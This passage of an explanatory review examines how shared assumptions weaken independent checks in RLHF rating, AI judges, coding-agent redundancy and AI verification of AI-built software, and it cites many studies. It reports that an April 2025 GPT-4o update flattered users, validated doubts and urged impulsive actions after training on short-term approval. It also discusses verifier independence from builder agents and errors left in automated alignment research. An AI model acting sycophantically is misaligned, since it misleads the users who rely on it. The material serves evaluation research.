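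They also point out that raters can misread a term consistently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may give the same rating every time. If the developers meant something else, the mismatch would show up only by asking raters how they understood the word or by comparing groups. Comparing groups of the developers' raters would reveal nothing if the developers had taught them all the same narrow meaning.

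### Whose judgement should the ratings express?

Overlap between developers and raters is a fault only if the ratings are meant to check the developers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. They may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave.

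When raters are used to extend the developers' judgement, as Coyne says they were for InstructGPT, it makes sense to choose people who agree with the developers and to overrule those who don't. The ratings can then show whether an answer matches what the developers want, but they won't reveal a mistake in what the developers want, so it would be misleading to call them an independent human check.

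When raters are meant to provide evidence, the same selection defeats the purpose, because it removes the people most likely to tell the developers something they don't know. Coyne classes Anthropic's early data as evidence, since Anthropic let workers decide what "helpful" meant and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". The workers' low agreement with the researchers is therefore hard to interpret. It would count as failure if they were meant to copy the researchers, but might be useful information if they were meant to add to what the researchers knew.

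Many instructions don't make the rater's role clear. OpenAI asked contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This ambiguity would also make any test for shared error harder to interpret, because some raters would be copying the developers while others worked independently, and nobody could tell their ratings apart.

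Coyne recommends separating the dimensions of a rating and deciding what role raters should play in each. For example, a developer might reasonably want raters to apply its own policy on tone uniformly, but ask independent experts whether medical advice is correct. It would then accept shared judgement on tone but avoid it on medicine, where its staff are more likely to hold false beliefs that matter.

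### AI judges that read the developer's document

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by applying principles that people have written. These principles influence the ratings even more than written instructions do with human raters, although the model's training data still affects how it interprets them.

Berlin and Swanda at Cisco describe a system that uses one long document for each kind of harmful content to generate the AI judge's prompt, the guidelines for human annotators, the explanation for customers and the test suites. Before this, Cisco had kept a public description, an annotators' workbook and a prompt in its software, and the three sometimes contradicted one another, for instance on whether criticising a public figure's professional performance could be harassment. The team debated such cases and recorded a ruling that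 all the other materials now follow.

Writing the single document helped by exposing those contradictions. But if the team made a wrong ruling, the judge, the annotators and the tests would all apply it, so their results would agree. Someone comparing the three older documents could at least have seen that the question was open.

AI judges followed the document more uniformly than people did. For non-violent crime, three human annotators did not all agree on the label for 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three AI models. Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases where most annotators disagreed with most models and found that the annotators had often departed from the rules, for example by flagging death threats that had no identifiable target.

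The researchers treat these departures as annotator errors, and by the document's standard they are. However, an annotator who flags a threat contrary to the rules may also be showing that the rule is bad. A judge that applies every rule exactly will produce fewer execution faults, but it will also give the rule writers fewer hints that a rule doesn't match their intent.

Disagreement between models can still help find gaps in the document, and Cisco uses it this way. It works best when two readings are possible, as with the PostgreSQL request. It doesn't help when the document clearly states the wrong rule, because the models will all read it the same way. Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies because related models share biases and may agree even when a definition is unclear.

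More agreement also doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. In *TaP* (2025), AI raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for three doctoral students. But *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that AI raters matched domain experts' judgements only about 64% of the time, compared with about 70% for human raters. The two projects used different tasks and the models are now old, so the figures illustrate the difference between agreement and accuracy but don't show how accurate today's AI judges are.

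### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's review had not stopped the release.

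The automatic evaluations had generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product with real users, the small number who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway, and later concluded that the testers had noticed a problem that its other measures missed. The evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and the A/B tests lacked the right signals.

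The training may have had the same weakness. OpenAI used signals such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A flattering answer can earn a thumbs-up in training and also make a new version popular in an A/B test. When training and review both depend on whether people like an answer soon after reading it, the review is poorly suited to detecting when people like bad answers.

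The case suggests, but doesn't prove, that a shared belief caused the failure. The evidence is OpenAI's own retrospective account, which doesn't show whether the people who chose the training signals also designed the tests. An independent team might also have failed to test for sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, unlike the clinic analyst, who hadn't considered cancellations. They also gave more weight to the numbers than to a warning from testers, an error of judgement that a separate reviewer might repeat.

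It is also a single case, and it became known because it went wrong. Many other updates have presumably used similar signals for both training and testing without such trouble, and a fair estimate of the risk would have to count them.

Among other changes, OpenAI promised more evaluations based on its Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave, and more opportunities for users to test models before release. These evaluations can catch a model that departs from the Model Spec, as this one apparently did, but not a mistake in the document itself. Wider testing could help find such mistakes if testers can say what worries them and aren't just asked whether they like the model.

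### A missing comparison

None of these studies varies the overlap between instruction writers and raters while keeping everything else the same. OpenAI's use of unscreened contractors comes fairly close, but OpenAI varied the screening, not who wrote the instructions. Berlin and Swanda varied the definitions but not how independent the raters were from the people who wrote them. Comparing Anthropic's results with OpenAI's doesn't help much, because the tasks, models, instructions and rater selection all differed.

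A direct test could adapt the experiment proposed earlier, using prompts from users who can still explain what they wanted. Two teams would separately write rating instructions, and members of both teams and a group of hired raters would later rate the same answers. The researchers would randomly give each hired rater one team's instructions, one team's instructions plus access to its chat room, or only a statement from the user. The users, who would not have seen either set of instructions, would then decide which ratings were wrong.

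Comparing raters who have a team's instructions with raters who have only the user's statement would show how much of a mistake passes to raters through the written instructions. If access to the chat room made raters miss more errors, informal guidance would be adding to the effect. If team members missed more errors than hired raters who had read everything the team wrote, that would be evidence of a same-person effect among the people who design RLHF.

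## Does a second reviewer, human or AI, solve the problem?

A second reviewer usually catches some errors that the author missed, but far fewer if the reviewer and the author both rely on the same written request. Most of the evidence comes from AI models rather than people, because researchers can easily have models produce dozens of separate programs and reviews. It suggests that giving a reviewer something new to check the work against helps more than adding reviewers.

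### Separate workers, one specification

A second reviewer only helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs have different mistakes. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

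Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later work traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 test cases. On the million further cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

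Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13.

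That was an execution fault, because the specification was right. Ron and colleagues also found an ambiguity in the specification's condition about angles. Two ways of measuring the angle are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers under the specification's rule for comparing numbers. Few programs failed for this reason, so the experiment is better evidence about hard tasks than about faulty specifications.

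Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of the drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

The results for the groups are close to what we would get if 18 of the 48 programs shared the circle mistake and failed on the same 419 cases. A vote then goes wrong on those cases whenever at least two of the three programs have the mistake. If a proportion p of programs share a mistake, the chance of this is about

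3p² − 2p³

If 18 of 48 programs share a mistake, a majority vote among three programs gives the wrong answer about 32% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a single program. Voting removes nearly all the failures that only one program has, but it barely reduces failures from a mistake this common. If more than half the programs shared the mistake, voting would make the wrong answer more likely. Programmers who worked from the clinic analyst's request might all count cancelled bookings as appointments, and then nearly every program would have the same mistake.

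Workers with different habits can do better. Almeida and colleagues paired AI-written programs with ones people had submitted to a contest website years earlier, and these mixed pairs usually gave the largest improvement. In one task, people's programs failed about 43% of the time on three-quarters of the test cases, while programs from commercial AI models failed on the same cases about 2.5% of the time. In another task, the AI models did badly on almost every test, perhaps because of the required output format.

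However, Almeida and colleagues counted a pair as failing only when both programs were wrong. When only one is wrong, someone still has to work out which of the two conflicting patient lists is right.

### When models agree on the wrong reading

If a model writes several programs from one request, differences in what they do can at least be a sign that the request is unclear, and some tools check for these differences. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested how reliable this sign is with three models, all now old.

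One task asked for the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. The programs all gave the same answer, so nothing suggested that the request could be read two ways.

Richter and Papadakis also tested models on versions of 378 short programming tasks with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. When a model wrote ten programs for a task, all ten behaved identically in 50% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. In 23% to 55% of cases, all ten were wrong in the same way, which Richter and Papadakis call detrimental semantic collapse. With the original descriptions, this happened in at least 10% of the tasks.

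Some of these descriptions didn't give enough information to work out the intended answer, so a person might have guessed wrong too, but might also have asked. In a simulation, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs gave different answers, and another model that knew the intended answer replied. Its success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% it reached with the original descriptions. In 23% of the tasks, it never asked because its programs all gave the same wrong answer.

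Writing more programs helps, but the cost rises quickly. To be 95% confident that a model has less than a 1% chance of producing a different reading, all of this many programs must agree:

ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

Richter and Papadakis estimated that this would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten programs per task. Even then, it could reveal only readings that the model sometimes produces.

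Using different models does not remove the problem, because they often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model chose the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

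We can express this overlap as a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

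### What a fresh session finds

Although a second model may add little, Sion and April found that a second session of the same model can still improve the tests. An agent built each of three small services from a written specification, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans, and wrote its own tests. Other sessions then wrote tests without seeing the agent's conversation or tests. Sion and April ran all the tests on versions of the services with 46 seeded faults.

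| Who wrote the tests | What they read | Seeded faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that built the service | Everything | 85.1% |
| Fresh session, same model | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Fresh session, same model | Specification and program together | 93.7% |
| Fresh session, same model | Specification first, then program | 95.4% |
| Another company's model | Specification first, then program | 85.1% |

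The session that read the specification first and the program later did better than the builder on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and the same on the rest. One of those faults concerned the key that stops a customer paying twice when they retry a payment. The specification ties the key to the user, but the faulty version tied it to the login session. The builder had written this part correctly but never tested it.

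So the agent's tests had a gap, but the agent did not hold a false belief. The result on ambiguity is more relevant. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification. Sessions that began with only the specification often asked about two of them, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. Neither the builder nor the session that read the program and specification together asked about either point. Perhaps a reader who has already seen one answer is less likely to notice the question. The analyst's colleague might likewise ask what counts as an appointment if they read the request before the list.

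The other company's model didn't ask about either point and found no more faults than the builder. Sion and April tried only one such model, and it may have been worse at testing.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found that review by a different model helped more than review by the same model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad maths problems. When it had a chance to revise its answers after a review, it got 58 right if the reviewer was another session of the same model and 64 if the reviewer was another company's model. The difference between 58 and 64 could easily be chance, but the reviewers behaved very differently. The same model objected to 85% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones, while the other company's model objected to 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones.

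A maths problem is a complete specification, so Tanveer's reviewers had only execution faults to find. Zietsman (2026) planted violations of specialist rules in code and showed it to four AI reviewers without a specification. In five attempts each, none of them noticed that one program broke a US medical coding rule about which diagnosis can come first. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, while Claude defended the swapped figures every time.

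Zietsman designed these small tests to show the problem, but they also illustrate that a different model can help when its training data happens to include the missing fact. No model's training data would include the fact that the clinic's calls are about repeat prescriptions.

There is also limited evidence that a fresh session reviews better than the original one. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. A fresh session found 27% of them, and a single review in the original session found 28%. The fresh session outperformed only a second review in the original session, which found 23% and raised more false alarms. Giving a fresh reviewer the original instructions did not improve the results. Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified.

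### Two calculations, one misunderstanding

An independent check can repeat the error it is supposed to catch. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and calculated each result in two ways, using different technology. The program reported an error if the two calculations disagreed. They agreed on all seven results, but three of those results were wrong.

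The largest error was in the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both methods gave 932, but a later check put the figure at 220. Both methods used the same list of status codes for objects that had gone and treated every other code as "still in orbit", but some of those other codes only indicated why a record had ended. For example, one catalogue's record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends when it docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue records its landing. Both records are correct, but the program counted them as a contradiction.

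Rovai had misunderstood a status code much as the clinic analyst misunderstood a row. A second calculation could not help because it was based on the same misunderstanding.

Rovai then asked three Claude models to write a second method and showed them the faulty code. Some requests called for an independent method, and some forbade sharing code. Of 75 attempts, 72 returned 932. Only one would have exposed the error, by stopping to list the codes it couldn't classify. Of the 30 attempts given the catalogue's own definitions, 29 still returned 932. One model correctly wrote that an exploded object continues as debris, but then counted it as the faulty code did.

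This study tested one family of models on one task, and none of the models could look anything up. Unlike Sion and April's most successful reviewers, they also saw the existing work from the start. That may have anchored them, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that reading order made the difference.

Rovai found the original mistake without a second reviewer, after deciding that the results "felt thin" and reading the catalogue's documentation. The corrected figure of 261 was also wrong, because it assumed that explosions and collisions always destroy an object. Three new automatic checks did not flag this. Rovai found the error by rereading the definitions line by line and checking each object's later history. Authors can evidently find their own false beliefs by returning to the source, though one pass may not be enough.

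### Three kinds of independence

Engineers who check critical systems have a more precise idea of independence than "someone else looked at it". IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Technical independence** means that the reviewers did not help to build the system and form their own understanding of the problem.
- **Managerial independence** means that a separate organisation decides what to check and how.
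- **Financial independence** means that the builders do not control the reviewers' budget.

Sion and April adapt technical, managerial and financial independence to AI agents. For technical independence, the verifier should not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may be a different model. For managerial independence, the builder must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. In place of financial independence, they propose that the verifier gain nothing from the builder's success. A verifier rewarded whenever the software passes has the same incentive as the builder to approve it.

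Managerial and financial independence protect reviewers from pressure to approve bad work. They would help if the analyst's manager wanted the list finished by noon, but they would not correct a false belief. An auditor from another organisation, with a separate budget and complete freedom to criticise, could still approve the list because it matches the request. Only technical independence could expose the mistake, and only if the auditor's understanding came partly from another source, such as the receptionist or the appointments table.

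### Missed errors and false alarms

An independent reviewer can still approve too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI models judge feedback that other models had written on school students' faulty programs. The judges approved more than 96% of the good feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the bad. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

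A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the bad feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges voted against it raised this to 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the good feedback. The improvement was modest, which suggests that most judges missed the same errors. Jain and colleagues also needed feedback that people had already marked in order to choose the threshold of four. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

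Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Bounded Loops* that if a second check can only reject work that the first has accepted, it can't let more errors through, but it can reject more good work. For example, in Tanveer's results, a model reviewing its own answers rejected 18 correct ones. It ignored 15 of these objections and kept the right answer, but in the other three cases it switched to a wrong one.

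Even a few bad tests can block a lot of good work. Only 0.7% of the tests from Sion and April's best reviewer were wrong. But a rule that every test must pass would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after they allowed for a fault in their own testing software. If each of 100 tests has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

A person therefore has to look at the failures. Sion and April recommend showing that person which tests the builder disputes and why, instead of just a verdict. Their extra reviews used 67,000 to 126,000 tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) per service. That probably costs less than another engineer's time, but the person who resolves the disputes has to be paid too.

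### Comparing the remedies

The escape formula has three parts: the shared difficulty, the same-person effect, and the product of the two failure rates. Different remedies act on different parts.

| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | What it can leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh reader reviews the output against the request | The same-person effect, E[s (a − r)] | Shared difficulty and mistakes in the request itself | The reader lacks the author's unwritten knowledge |
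| The reviewer learns the purpose before reading the request | Shared difficulty, Cov(s, r), where the request hides the error | False beliefs in the explanation of the purpose | Someone who knows the purpose has to explain it |
| Someone fixes the checks before seeing the output | The chance of missing an error, a or r, because the output can't influence the checks | False beliefs of whoever wrote the checks | Wrong checks block good work |
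| The author and an outsider both review, and either can object | The chance of missing an error that one of them can see | Errors that neither can see | Two reviews and two sets of false alarms |

A fresh reader is the easiest second reviewer to arrange and has the most direct evidence behind it, though that evidence comes mainly from studies using AI models and deliberately inserted faults. The benefit depends on the author's errors being false beliefs rather than omissions.

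Explaining the purpose first should help reviewers notice omissions. A colleague who knows that the calls are about repeat prescriptions can ask why the list includes patients who take no medication. No study described here tests this order directly. The closest evidence is that non-experts judged search results better when they had a statement of what the searcher wanted. Song's reviewers gained nothing from seeing the original instructions, but instructions are not the same as a purpose. Where possible, someone other than the author, such as the clinic manager, should explain the purpose, because the author may pass on the belief that every row is a visit.

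Fixing the checks in advance prevents a reviewer from lowering their standards to fit the output. In Sion and April's study, tests written before the reviewer saw the program produced 213 of the best reviewer's 220 detections. Tests written afterwards produced 186 of the same detections and 7 others. Reviewers should still be free to add checks later, since people often discover what they want by seeing a result.

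These remedies address different problems from waiting before self-review, which may refresh the author's attention but doesn't change their beliefs. They also do more than asking a reader to play a role, which gives the reader no new information.

The value of pairing an author with an outsider depends on why the specification is wrong, and the invented figures from the earlier worked example show how much. When two reviewers work separately, an error escapes only if both miss it, so the escape rate is E[s a r] for an author and an outsider and E[s r²] for two outsiders. The table assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent within each kind of case.

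| Reviewers | Escapes per 10,000 cases if authors miss 90% of their errors on hard cases | Escapes if authors know the missing facts and miss only 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Author alone | 360 | 240 |
| One outsider | 246 | 246 |
| Author and one outsider | 207 | 123 |
| Two outsiders | 154 | 154 |

A second outsider is more useful than the author when false beliefs are the main problem, but less useful when the main problem is unwritten knowledge. An organisation that doesn't know which problem it faces could have the author and one outsider review separately, since this pairing has fewer escapes in both columns than either reviewer alone.

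Reviewers should record their objections before discussing them, because an author can persuade an outsider that a correct objection is wrong. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of good cases, independently of each other, 9.75% of good cases will get at least one rejection.

Cuadron and Gupta also want to keep the person who wrote the request involved. They argue that only that person can judge whether the result meets the request, and that developers should show that person more of the result instead of adding rounds of review. When one agent delegates to others, they want the person's verdict to go directly to the agent that did the work. This makes sense for omissions and misreadings, but it would not be enough for a false belief like the analyst's.

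### When errors build up across reviewed work

The risk is greater when people combine many pieces of work that have all passed similar reviews than when they rely on a single piece. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider AI agents that carry out alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Developers would use the results to judge whether the next, more capable system is safe. The researchers argue that this judgement could be badly overconfident even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

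Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how the system behaves. If that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and every study would miss the problem if it were, then the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%, however many more studies the agents produce using the same theory.

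Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such overlap. The agents share training data and methods, human reviewers share biases, and the studies share assumptions. They also expect training to increase the overlap. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. In terms of the escape formula, training would concentrate s on cases where r is high, and so increase the shared difficulty.

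This claim rests on argument rather than measurement. Human researchers share assumptions too, and failed experiments have often led science to correct them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety research can't rely on this, because the failed experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. They suggest, among other things, having agents condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies, so that people could examine each one more closely and have fewer hidden connections to trace.
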